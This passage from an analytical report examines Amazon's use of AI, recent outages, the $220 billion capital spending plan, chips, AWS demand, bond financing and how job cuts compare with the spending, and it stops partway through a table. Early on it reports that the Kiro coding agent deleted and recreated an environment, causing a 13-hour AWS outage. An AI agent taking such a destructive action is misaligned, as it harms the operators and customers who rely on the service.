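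Amazon disputed this account. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the extent of the damage to its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too far.

Amazon's reply is narrower than it may appear, because a change based on bad advice from an AI tool could reasonably count as "GenAI-assisted" even if AI wrote none of the code. The reply also covered only a few recent outages, while the deleted reference was to a pattern over several months. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* set out both accounts.

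The two sides also disagree about whether Amazon then added approval requirements. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for AI-assisted work were false. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reported that Amazon had temporarily tightened the rules, though Amazon told the publication that the meeting itself was routine.

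In an earlier failure that involved Kiro more directly, part of AWS was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after Kiro deleted and recreated a software environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had set the access controls incorrectly, and said the failure affected only one service in one region. Kiro's actions and the access settings could both have contributed, because an agent given too much access can do a lot of damage in a few seconds.

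Amazon does not seem to have published separate failure rates for AI-assisted changes and other changes, so it isn't possible to tell from the outages whether AI-assisted changes fail more often. But more deployments can cause more outages even at a constant failure rate. If one in 10,000 deployments causes a serious failure and engineers deploy three times as often, serious failures will triple too.

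### AI in customer service

Jassy wrote in the June 2025 memo that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot with generative AI. The chatbot handles common requests such as returns, refunds and cancellations. Jassy had described the new version at AWS's annual conference in December 2024. It can use the customer's identity and order history to predict which item a question is about and suggest where to return it. If it predicts that a customer is getting frustrated, it transfers the conversation to a person.

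Jassy said customer satisfaction was five percentage points higher than with the old chatbot. That measures quality, but does not show how much work the chatbot takes away from staff. A better measure of that is the "automation rate", which the Amazon researcher Jared Kramer described in 2020. It counts a conversation as a success only if the chatbot completes the request without a person and the customer does not contact Amazon again within 24 hours.

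Suppose customers make 100 requests and the chatbot resolves 40, leaving 60 for staff. If it improves and resolves 60%, staff handle 40, a third fewer than before. But if the number of requests also grows by 20%, staff handle 48, a fifth fewer. To work out how many people it could do without, Amazon would need to know both the share of requests the chatbot resolves and how fast requests are growing.

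In his 2025 letter to shareholders, Jassy listed customer service among the early uses of AI that were saving companies a lot of money. He was writing about companies in general. Any similar savings at Amazon would mostly come from reducing the work of people who answer customers. The office workers who lost their jobs in October 2026 are more likely to have planned the service or built its software. A better chatbot could make some of those jobs unnecessary too, for instance by reducing the number of contact centre shifts to plan, but it also needs engineers.

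### AI in seller support

Merchants use Amazon's AI tools to write product pages and get advice on selling. Jassy wrote in his memo that nearly half a million merchants were using the tools by June 2025. He called the resulting pages "measurably better" but gave no figures. Amazon has also launched an AI-generated "canvas" for sellers, GeekWire reported. Its Seller Assistant, upgraded in September 2025, can watch for problems with a merchant's stock and account and, with the merchant's permission, act on them.

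A tool that lets a merchant write a product page in five minutes instead of an hour saves time for the merchant rather than for Amazon's staff. An assistant that explains why a payment is late, or corrects a listing before Amazon blocks it, can reduce the number of cases Amazon's support staff have to handle.

Disputes are harder to automate. A merchant whose account Amazon has suspended may need to prove that its goods are genuine, and a wrong decision can ruin a small business. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise a platform's decisions on complaints about suspensions, so Amazon cannot leave those decisions entirely to software there. Support staff may therefore handle fewer but harder cases.

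The number of merchants using the tools shows that they are popular. Judging their effect on jobs would require data on how many support cases each merchant opens, and how long staff spend on each case, before and after merchants began using the tools.

### Whether AI has let Amazon remove jobs

The evidence that Amazon's staff use AI is strong, even if some of the activity is fake. The evidence that AI raises output is good for particular projects but weak for the company as a whole. There is little public evidence beyond Jassy's forecast that AI has already let Amazon remove jobs.

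If a team of ten engineers saves 20% of its time, the saving equals two full-time jobs, but it is spread across the team as one day a week per person. To cut two jobs, a manager has to redistribute the work and decide that the team does not need to produce more. Amazon has usually had more ideas than engineers to build them, which is a reason to keep all ten. A single large project is easier to staff with fewer people from the start, as with Bedrock, but the engineers it no longer needs can move to other work.

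The best evidence that AI caused a cut would be a team that does the same work with fewer people because software does the rest. Amazon does not seem to have described any of its layoffs this way. It denied that AI was behind the December 2026 cuts, according to *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026), an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert. Galetti wrote in August that the tools were expanding what people could do, "not replacing it". Both statements are in Amazon's interest, since employees are unlikely to embrace a tool they expect to lose their jobs to.

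Amazon's hiring somewhat supports its position. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, planned to hire 11,000 interns and junior employees in 2026, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. Junior engineers do much of the routine coding that Kiro can now do, so a company that already expected AI to replace them would have little reason to recruit so many.

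## What the $220 billion buys

The $220 billion is the cash Amazon expects to spend in 2026 on long-lasting assets across the whole company. Most of it is for AWS and AI, but it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. Headlines tend to present it as a bill for AI, as in Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026).

### What the figure includes

Amazon does not seem to have published a breakdown. When it announced the plan in February, at about $200 billion, Amazon (2026) named AI, chips, robotics and satellites as the opportunities behind it. Andy Jassy told investors on 30 July that the majority of the spending would support AI and AWS, according to StatementDog's transcript of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). A majority would be anything over $110 billion, but the real amount is probably much higher, because Brian Olsavsky, the finance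 chief, described the spending in both the second and third quarters as mainly for AWS and AI.

Amazon has given a few details about three parts of the remaining spending, but no dollar figure for any of them. In its 2025 annual report, Amazon said it expected to spend more on warehouse and delivery capacity in 2026. It also planned to more than double its number of robotic arms that year. Amazon Leo, its satellite internet service, had almost 400 satellites in orbit by July, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported plans to launch a few thousand more.

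The $220 billion excludes some of Amazon's spending on AI. Amazon's annual report lists investments in other companies, including the AI developer Anthropic, separately from capital spending. Rent on leased data centres is generally an operating expense, so it isn't part of the total either.

### From $128 billion to $220 billion

The Associated Press's figure of $128 billion for 2025 matches the $128.3 billion in Amazon's annual report. Amazon measures capital spending as what it pays for property and equipment, minus incentives from suppliers and money from selling old assets. That is why it reported $53.1 billion for the second quarter of 2026, less than the $54.2 billion it paid for property and equipment.

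| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $77.7 billion | |
| 2025 | $128.3 billion | +65% |
| 2026, as forecast in February | About $200 billion | +56% |
| 2026, as forecast in July and October | About $220 billion | +71% |

The February plan was 25% above the $160 billion Wall Street expected, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* (2026). Jassy denied that it was a "quixotic top-line grab", meaning an attempt to increase sales with no regard for profit.

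D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* that Jassy attributed the July increase mainly to the higher cost of memory chips. Most of the extra $20 billion therefore covers higher prices for equipment that Amazon already planned to buy, and it adds little computing power.

Amazon can pass on only part of that increase. Jassy told investors that prices in signed contracts hold until the contracts end, while prices in new contracts reflect current costs. Amazon will therefore earn less than it intended on the servers it buys for customers who signed before memory prices rose.

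Amazon confirmed the $220 billion on 29 October and said it would spend "meaningfully more in 2027" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Jassy said Amazon had planned its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters.

Amazon's capital spending would have to fall by over a third from the third quarter to the fourth for the year's total to match the $220 billion forecast. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026) gives $53.1 billion for the second quarter and $75.9 billion for the third. That makes $172.2 billion in nine months and leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter. Amazon may have made some large payments early, or it may end the year above $220 billion. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, the total would be about $248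 billion.

### From land to revenue

Amazon buys land, secures electricity, and then puts up a building with the power and cooling equipment that thousands of servers need. Data-centre companies usually measure their capacity in gigawatts of electricity, because the power supply limits how many chips they can run. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts in 2025 and plans to double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Bets $200 Billion on AI* (2026).

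Amazon then buys servers, which contain the chips, and networking equipment to connect them. Customers rent the servers or pay to use AI models that run on them. Jassy told investors in July that Amazon starts spending on a data centre about two years before it can install servers, but usually buys the servers only a few months before using them. On average, servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in a little under three years.

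With Jassy's figures, the timetable for a data centre that Amazon started in January 2026 would look roughly like this:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | Amazon starts spending on land, power and the building |
| Autumn 2027 | Amazon buys servers and networking equipment |
| January 2028 | Customers start using the servers, and revenue begins |
| Late 2030 | The servers have paid for themselves |
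| 2033 or 2034 | Amazon replaces the servers but keeps the building |
| 2058 or later | The building reaches the end of its expected life |

The profit depends on how long the servers stay in use. Suppose a $100 server brings in the same amount of cash each year and pays for itself in three years. The gain would be about $67 after five years and $100 after six. If customers stopped using it after three years, there would be no gain. This example leaves out the cost of the building, which Jassy expects to house five or six generations of servers.

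The delay also makes it misleading to compare this year's spending with this year's sales. AWS earned its third-quarter revenue largely from data centres that Amazon began building in 2024 or earlier. Some of the $220 billion will earn nothing until 2028. As long as AWS is growing quickly, Amazon is paying for more data centres than it has open, which reduces its free cash flow even if every project eventually makes money.

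### Amazon's own chips

Amazon designs two main kinds of chip for its data centres. Trainium is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the huge number of calculations needed to train and run AI models. Graviton is a general-purpose processor for websites, databases and other ordinary computing. AI companies use Graviton too, because general-purpose processors handle much of the work when an AI agent uses a tool such as a search engine.

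Designing its own chips lets Amazon avoid paying another designer's profit margin. In his April letter to shareholders, Jassy expected Trainium to save "tens of billions of capex dollars per year", SiliconANGLE reported. He also expected it to add several percentage points to the operating margin on running AI models, compared with using other companies' chips. If he is right about the capital savings, the $220 billion would be considerably larger without Trainium. Both figures are Amazon's forecasts, which outsiders cannot check without knowing what it pays for each kind of chip.

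There is better evidence that customers want the chips. In July, Jassy said 98% of the 1,000 largest customers of AWS's main computing service used Graviton. GeekWire reported that two large customers had asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026, and that Amazon refused. Customers had also committed by April to spend more than $225 billion on Trainium, and had reserved most of the coming Trainium4 generation, according to VectorShift (2026).

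The chips business had annualised revenue of more than $25 billion in the second quarter. Amazon earns this by renting out machines that contain the chips, which it does not yet sell separately. In April, Amazon estimated that the business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold chips to AWS and outside companies as other chipmakers do. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027. That could reduce its need for capital, because the buyers would pay for the data centres.

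Amazon still buys many chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, and Jassy expects customers to want Nvidia's chips for as long as he can foresee. In October he said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, but he did not say how many were Trainium.

### The case for the spending

AWS's growth has accelerated for six quarters in a row. Its backlog, the value of services that customers have ordered but not yet received, is growing even faster:

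| Quarter of 2026 | AWS sales | Growth in a year | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $37.6 billion | 28% | $364 billion |
| Second | $42.2 billion | 37% | $496 billion |
| Third | $46.0 billion | 39% | $578 billion |

The third-quarter backlog equals about three years of sales at the current rate. The backlog figure comes from 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the October call. AWS has also sold much of the capacity it has yet to build. In an interview on the a16z podcast, Jassy said AWS had sold out for 2026 apart from some capacity it keeps for short-term use. Customers had taken most of the large allocations for 2027 and a sizeable part of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s $220 Billion 2026 Spending Plan Still Leaves AWS Demand Unmet* (2026).

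In the third-quarter results, Jassy forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The 2027 forecast is plausible because Amazon plans to double its power capacity in two years. That means adding about 41% a year, so AWS could grow that fast by filling the new data centres at current prices. Amazon does not seem to have published a similar capacity target for 2028.

The backlog alone does not guarantee this growth. If AWS's sales reach $50 billion in the fourth quarter, its 2026 total will be about $176 billion. Growth of 40% a year would then take sales to about $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028. Jassy said that most AI capacity now goes to customers on contracts of at least five years. Spread evenly over five years, the backlog would bring in about $116 billion a year, less than half of the 2027 figure. The rest would have to come from new contracts and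 pay-as-you-go customers.

Jassy also expects AWS to reach $1 trillion in annual sales within five to ten years. Sales are now $184 billion on an annualised basis, so they would have to grow about 40% a year to get there in five years, or 18% a year to get there in ten. The ten-year timeline is ambitious but believable. To meet the five-year one, AWS would have to keep growing at almost exactly its present rate while becoming more than five times as large.

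### Dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI

A large part of the backlog comes from two AI developers. EcomCrew reported that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed more than $100 billion to AWS. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to a deal of similar size in April. If the backlog includes both deals in full and AWS has delivered little of either so far, they make up at least 35% of it.

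The Anthropic deal also probably accounts for most of the backlog's recent growth. VectorShift's first-quarter figure of $364 billion excludes the deal, and the backlog rose by $132 billion in the second quarter. If Amazon added the deal in that quarter, as seems likely, it makes up about three-quarters of the increase.

Amazon has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *Andy Jassy’s annual shareholder letter covers AI chips, drones, satellites, grocery* (2026). Some of that money can return to Amazon as payment for computing, which makes demand look stronger than it would if they had to raise all their money elsewhere. But each company has committed more than $100 billion, so most of the payments must come from their own sales or from other investors.

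These stakes expose Amazon to the same risk twice. If Anthropic ran into trouble, AWS could lose one of its largest customers and Amazon's investment could lose value at the same time. So far the investment has risen in value, and Amazon recorded $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on it in the third quarter of 2025 alone.

On the October call, Jassy described the backlog as diversified. Amazon listed new AWS agreements with Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Verizon and many others, though the list also included OpenAI. The company did not disclose the value of any of these agreements or its largest customers' share of the backlog. The backlog could therefore include hundreds of customers and still get a third or more of its value from two of them.

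### The risk of overbuilding

Many investors fear that AI will not bring enough productivity and profit to justify the spending, D'Innocenzio reported in July. Technology companies would then have built more data centres than customers want to use. The Daily Upside summed up Jassy's April letter as "What bubble?" and added that he had to say so.

AWS's AI revenue is still small compared with the investment. In the second quarter it was running at just over $25 billion a year, about 15% of AWS's total, while Amazon as a whole planned $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. The two-year delay explains much of the gap. AI revenue rose from about $15 billion to $25 billion a year in a single quarter, and the increase accounted for roughly half of AWS's growth. Jassy adds that AI customers buy more ordinary storage and computing, which do not count as AI revenue.

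His main answer to the fear of overbuilding is that Amazon does not commit all the money at once. It buys servers only when it can see the demand, and "if the demand isn't there, we won't spend the capital". This limits the risk, but Amazon still has to commit to land, power and buildings two years ahead. Five-year contracts also make it harder to stop buying servers, because Amazon has to deliver the computing it has already sold.

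Older chips have kept their value so far. 华尔街见闻 reported that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than it did in the first half of 2026. This is useful evidence against the worry that AI chips become obsolete before they pay for themselves. But customers who cannot get new chips will pay more for old ones, so prices during a shortage are a poor guide to what a five-year-old chip would earn in a normal market.

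Shortages can also inflate orders, because a company that fears running out of computing power may reserve more than it needs. Long contracts make over-ordering expensive and therefore less likely, provided that the customer can pay for the whole term.

Much of the demand for AI after 2028 depends on ordinary companies. Jassy divides this demand into three parts. At one end, AI developers and a few very popular applications use enormous amounts of computing. At the other, companies use AI to cut costs, for example in customer service or fraud detection. In the middle is the everyday software that companies already run, most of which makes little use of AI. He expects this middle part to become the largest, but told investors he did not know whether it would grow as steeply as demand from AI developers has.

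If it does grow that fast, AWS can fill its new data centres even if one of the AI developers fails. If companies adopt AI slowly, AWS will depend on a few customers for longer, just as its largest batch of new capacity opens. Amazon could use some of the buildings for ordinary computing instead. Jassy estimates that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes on systems outside the cloud, but he expects the move to the cloud to take 10 to 20 years, so it may not fill an empty data centre quickly.

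Overbuilding looks unlikely in 2026 and 2027 because customers have already committed to most of the capacity. The risk is greater for data centres that open from 2028, and Amazon is already paying for some of those. *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026) argues that the second quarter strengthened the investment case for AWS but also showed the rising cost of building for AI.

Amazon also argues that it can make money where weaker competitors cannot. It owns most of its capacity or leases it for long periods. Jassy said that cloud companies that rent from "neoclouds", newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips, have operating margins about 35 percentage points lower on that capacity. If prices fell, Amazon could stay profitable for longer than those companies. But it could not walk away from a data centre it owned and no longer needed, as a company on a short lease could.

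### Spending at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

Amazon's plan is the largest of the four for 2026, though Alphabet, Google's parent company, is close behind. In July, Alphabet raised its 2026 forecast from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. It spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, D'Innocenzio reported, compared with Amazon's $75.9 billion.

Early in 2026, Meta expected to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion that year. Microsoft was on course for roughly $145 billion at around the same time, and in July it did not announce a big increase in its AI spending. Both figures may be out of date, and Microsoft's annual totals cover a different period because its financial year ends in June.

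Amazon may not be the largest spender on AI, because its $220 billion also covers warehouses, delivery and satellites. AWS and AI would have to receive at least 89% of that total to match the bottom of Alphabet's spending range, though not all of Alphabet's spending is for AI either. Meta is investing heavily in data centres, mostly for its own services, but it is also a new AWS customer, so some of Amazon's spending serves Meta.

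Cloud companies have committed more than $800 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Commitments of that size support Jassy's claim that demand is strong, since several well-informed companies have reached the same conclusion. They also increase the risk that the companies will all open new capacity at about the same time and have to cut prices to fill it.

Competition gives Amazon another reason to keep building. Google's cloud sales grew by 82% in the second quarter, more than twice as fast as AWS's, although from a smaller base. A customer that cannot get capacity from AWS can go to another provider, and moving a large system back is slow and expensive. Jassy wrote in his April letter that Amazon was investing to be "the meaningful leader" and would not be conservative (Quartz, 2026).

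## How the spending is paid for, and what job cuts contribute

Amazon's businesses brought in enough cash to cover about four-fifths of what it spent on property and equipment in the year to September 2026. Borrowing and cash reserves had to cover the rest. The job cuts saved far too little to pay for much of the capital spending, though they matter more for Amazon's profit.

### Free cash flow

Free cash flow is the cash a company gets from running its business minus the cash it spends on property and equipment. In the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon had an operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and a free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion. Its net spending on property and equipment was therefore $210.7 billion (168.3 + 42.4). The same calculation gives the other figures in the third column:

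| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29% in a year, but its capital spending grew by 82%. The cash left over after that spending fell, mostly in the last three months.

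The $210.7 billion covers a different period from the $220 billion plan, which is for calendar year 2026. If Amazon spends $220 billion in 2026 and its operating cash flow stays at about $168 billion, its capital spending will exceed that cash flow by about $52 billion. The gap could be wider in 2027, when Amazon expects to spend more.

Free cash flow leaves out the money Amazon puts into other companies, so Amazon needed more outside money than the $42.4 billion suggests. By October 2026 it had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, as Herrera reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (2026), citing Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Accounts of Andy Jassy's letter to shareholders in April had put the investment at $8 billion.

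Net income is a poor guide to how much Amazon can afford. It was $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but this included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from Amazon's investments in Anthropic. Gains on shares that Amazon still holds don't give it cash to spend. It could raise cash by selling some of the shares, which would be easier once Anthropic is listed.

Amazon also buys some property and equipment on credit from its suppliers. At the end of 2025, it owed $10.2 billion more for property and equipment it had already received than it had a year earlier, according to the notes to its annual accounts. This credit delays the cash payment but does not reduce it.

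### Two figures for the third quarter

Reports give Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 as either $75.9 billion or $77.3 billion. The lower figure is Amazon's usual net measure, which subtracts supplier incentives and proceeds from asset sales. The higher one is almost certainly the amount before those deductions.

The table above supports this explanation. The twelve-month total of net spending rose by $41.7 billion between June and September, as the third quarter of 2026 replaced the third quarter of 2025. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) put spending in the earlier quarter at $34.2 billion. Adding the two gives $75.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the lower figure must be net.

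Both figures are correct, but the net figure is the right one to use with free cash flow and the $220 billion plan, because Amazon also calculates those after the deductions.

### Borrowing in 2026

By 7 July, Amazon had issued $92 billion of debt in 2026, more than Alphabet, Meta or Oracle, according to Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*. A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The company receives the money at once, pays interest, and repays the full amount on a fixed date. Amazon sold bonds in five currencies during the year:

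| Date | Currency | Amount | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | US dollar | $37 billion | $37 billion |
| March | Euro | €14.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| May | Swiss franc | Not given | About $3.4 billion |
| June | Canadian dollar | C$14 billion | $10 billion |
| July | US dollar | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| September | Pound sterling | £4.25 billion | $5.8 billion |
| December | US dollar (convertible) | $13 billion | $13 billion |
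| **Total** | | | **About $111 billion** |

The Swiss franc figure is approximate because it is the $92 billion minus the other sales up to July. AskFuzz's *Amazon plans $25B US bond sale for AI infrastructure* (2026) lists the euro sale, and Stanciuc's *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (2026) gives the Canadian one.

Amazon raised about $98 billion of this by the end of September, more than twice the year's shortfall in free cash flow. It could use the rest to repay old debt, invest in other companies or pay for equipment that had not yet arrived.

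Amazon could also have paid for much of the construction from its reserves. It started the year with $90.1 billion in cash, cash equivalents and restricted cash, up from $82.3 billion a year earlier (Amazon, 2026). Covering a $42.4 billion gap would have used almost half of that. A retailer has good reason to keep a large reserve, because after Christmas it has to pay suppliers and merchants for what it sold during the holidays.

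Amazon set aside the money from its July bond sale for "general corporate purposes", although headlines described the sale as funding for AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said these purposes could include future capital spending or repaying existing debt, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026). Nobody outside Amazon can therefore match a particular bond to a particular data centre. AI is still the main reason Amazon needs to borrow so much, since its operating cash flow would easily have covered the previous year's level of capital spending.

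### Whether investors will keep lending

In March, lenders eagerly placed orders worth $158 billion for Amazon's dollar and euro bonds, which together formed the largest corporate bond sale ever, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever*. Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* (2026) reported that shareholders were already increasingly worried that the spending on AI might not pay off. Bondholders only need Amazon to be able to repay them, while shareholders need the data centres to earn a good return.

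By July, lenders wanted better terms. Gerut reported that Amazon offered 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on its longest bonds, and Bank of America wrote that "investors are pushing back". The bank did not consider the resistance serious. Orders peaked at about $62 billion, 2.5 times the amount on sale, and fell to about $41 billion after the banks selling the bonds reduced the yield on offer. Even on the whole $25 billion sale, an extra 0.21 percentage points would cost Amazon only about $53 million a year.

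In September, investors sought 2.5 times the amount of sterling bonds that Amazon offered, compared with five times for Alphabet's sterling sale in February. Gordon Shannon, a partner at TwentyFour Asset Management, told Reuters that "demand is not unlimited" (Bahceli, *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first sterling bond sale*). Yields ranged from about 5.2% on the three-year bonds to 6.7% on the 19-year bonds.

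In December, Amazon sold a convertible bond, which the holder can exchange for shares. It pays 0.75% interest, and each $1,000 can be exchanged for 2.9306 shares, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030* (2026). Investors accept the low interest because they could gain from the exchange if the share price exceeds about $341, which is 30% above the price on the day of the sale. At $400 a share, each $1,000 of the bond could be exchanged for shares worth $1,172. If the price stays below $341, the holder can wait for repayment in January 2030.

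Amazon pays more for this borrowing than the low interest rate. Issuing new shares would dilute existing shareholders' stakes, so Amazon is spending about $1.4 billion on contracts that limit the dilution. Spread over the roughly three years until repayment, the contracts add about 3.4% a year, bringing the total annual cost to a little over 4%.

If the $98 billion of ordinary bonds pays an average of 4.5%, the interest comes to about $4.4 billion a year. The 4.5% is an assumption, as rates vary by currency, and Swiss franc and euro bonds usually pay less than sterling ones. Amazon paid $1.5 billion of interest on its debt in 2025, not counting interest that it added to the cost of assets under construction.

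### Depreciation and the life of a server

For most equipment, the yearly depreciation charge is the cost divided by the useful life:

depreciation per year = cost ÷ useful life

If Amazon buys $100 billion of servers and expects to use them for five years, it deducts $20 billion a year from profit. The deduction falls to $16.7 billion a year if it expects six years of use and rises to $25 billion if it expects four, but Amazon pays the same amount of cash in each case.

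Amazon has changed its estimate of server life three times since the start of 2022:

| Date | Change | Effect on that year's depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Servers from four years to five, networking equipment from five to six | −$3.6 billion |
| January 2024 | Servers from five years to six | Lower |
| January 2025 | Some servers and networking equipment from six years back to five | +$1.4 billion |

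Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon attributing the 2022 change to improvements in its hardware, software and data centre designs. In 2025, Amazon said it was shortening the useful life because technology, particularly AI, was developing faster. This fits the common worry that AI chips become outdated quickly, although Amazon shortened the life of only some of its equipment, and by only one year.

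Estimates of how long equipment will last can affect profit as much as a large round of layoffs. At the end of 2025, Amazon had servers and networking equipment that had cost $172.5 billion, up from $113.2 billion a year earlier, according to figures from its annual report on edgar.tools. Depreciation on all of it would be $28.7 billion a year over six years, or $34.5 billion a year over five. The $5.8 billion difference is of the same order as a year's pay for 30,000 corporate employees. This calculation is rough because some of the equipment may already be fully depreciated.

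Depreciation also lags behind spending. Amazon starts to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use, and at the end of 2025 the company had $71.7 billion of construction in progress. Much of the $220 billion will therefore have little effect on profit until 2027 or later.

### US tax rules on equipment

Amazon can deduct the cost of a server from its taxable income much faster than it depreciates the server in its accounts. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, lets companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they start using it. Under the previous rules, the share they could deduct immediately was 40% in 2025 and would have fallen to zero by 2027. Servers in the United States qualify, but most of the cost of a building does not.

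Suppose Amazon buys $100 billion of servers for its American data centres and pays the federal tax rate of 21%. Deducting the full cost in the first year lowers that year's tax by $21 billion, if Amazon has enough taxable income. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save $4.2 billion each year. The total is $21 billion either way, but with the immediate deduction Amazon has an extra $16.8 billion after the first year. In effect, the government gives it an interest-free loan, which it repays through higher taxes over the next four years. If Amazon buys more servers each year, the new deductions keep postponing the repayment.

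Amazon paid $8.3 billion in income taxes in 2025, after the law changed, down from $12.3 billion in 2024, although its operating income rose. The rule on equipment accounts for only part of the $4 billion drop. The same law restored an immediate deduction for research done in the United States, which includes much software development, and Amazon generally owes no tax on a gain in its Anthropic stake until it sells.

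The tax rule improves free cash flow but does nothing for operating income, which Amazon calculates before tax.

### What severance costs

Amazon recorded about $2.7 billion of severance costs in 2025, including $1.8 billion in the third quarter and $730 million in the fourth. The third quarter ended four weeks before Amazon announced the first large round of cuts. Companies generally have to record severance once layoffs are probable and they can estimate the cost, so Amazon must have been fairly certain of its plans by the end of that quarter.

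The charges for those two quarters total $2.53 billion, or about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs cut in October 2025 and January 2026. If the $1.8 billion covered only the first 14,000 jobs, the charges would be $129,000 per job for that round and, with the other $730 million, only $46,000 per job for the next 16,000. There is no obvious reason for such a large difference, so the first charge probably also covered some of the January cuts, which would mean that Amazon had planned both rounds by September 2025.

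The charges may include a few employees outside these rounds. Amazon may also have recorded more severance in 2026, which would raise the average.

### The job cuts compared with the spending

If we assume that each corporate job costs Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting 1,000 jobs, slightly more than the reported limit for Stores in October 2026, would save $0.25 billion a year, or 0.1% of the planned $220 billion in capital spending. Cutting 30,000 would save $7.5 billion, or 3.4%. Amazon plans to spend the first amount about every ten hours and the second about every 12 days.

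Amazon does not publish the average cost of a corporate job, but its severance charges allow a rough check on the $250,000 figure. Amazon's 2022 formula gives ten weeks of severance for five years of service. If the average employee received that plus 13 weeks of pay during the notice period, and the charge covers all 23 weeks, then $84,000 per job implies annual pay of about $190,000, and $129,000 implies about $290,000. The average for these cuts is probably nearer the lower figure, because the higher one does not account for how small the second charge was. Both estimates would be too high if the average employee had worked at Amazon for more than five years.

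Those figures cover pay but leave out most stock and benefits, so the table below also includes a deliberately high cost of $400,000. The percentages are of the $220 billion, and the last column subtracts the $2.53 billion of severance.

| Yearly cost per job | 1,000 jobs | 30,000 jobs | 30,000 jobs, first year after severance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $190,000 | $0.19 billion (0.09%) | $5.7 billion (2.6%) | $3.2 billion (1.4%) |
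| $250,000 | $0.25 billion (0.11%) | $7.5 billion (3.4%) | $5.0 billion (2.3%) |
| $290,000 | $0.29 billion (0.13%) | $8.7 billion (4.0%) | $6.2 billion (2.8%) |
| $400,000 | $0.40 billion (0.18%) | $12.0 billion (5.5%) | $9.5 billion (4.3%) |

Even by the highest estimate, the job cuts would pay for only about 5% of the spending. At $250,000 per job, Amazon would have to cut 880,000 jobs to save $220 billion a year. It had only 300,000 to 350,000 corporate employees before the cuts began, and dismissing all of them would pay for at most about 40% of the plan.

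The table also overstates the savings because it leaves out the pay of any replacements, although Amazon kept hiring in some areas. The $400,000 row includes pay in shares, which counts as an expense but uses no cash when Amazon issues new shares. Cutting a job that pays $100,000 a year in shares therefore raises profit by more than it raises the cash available for servers.

Operating cash flow already covers most of the $220 billion, so the savings from job cuts could instead be compared with the $42.4 billion shortfall. The cuts look more important on that basis, because a $7.5 billion saving would cover 18% of the shortfall. But interest on this year's ordinary bonds, at about $4.4 billion, would use up more than half of that saving. Cutting 1,000 jobs would cover only 0.6% of the shortfall.

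### The job cuts compared with profit

The better argument for a link between the job cuts and the data centres is that executives need the cuts to protect the profit margin that investors watch. Amazon buys a server once, but cutting a job saves a salary every year. That saving directly reduces operating expenses, so it can offset the rising depreciation on data centres. On this argument, Amazon could pay for the chips without the job cuts.

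The numbers give this argument real support for the large rounds. At $250,000 per job, the savings compare with Amazon's results as follows:

| Compared with | 1,000 jobs ($0.25 billion) | 30,000 jobs ($7.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
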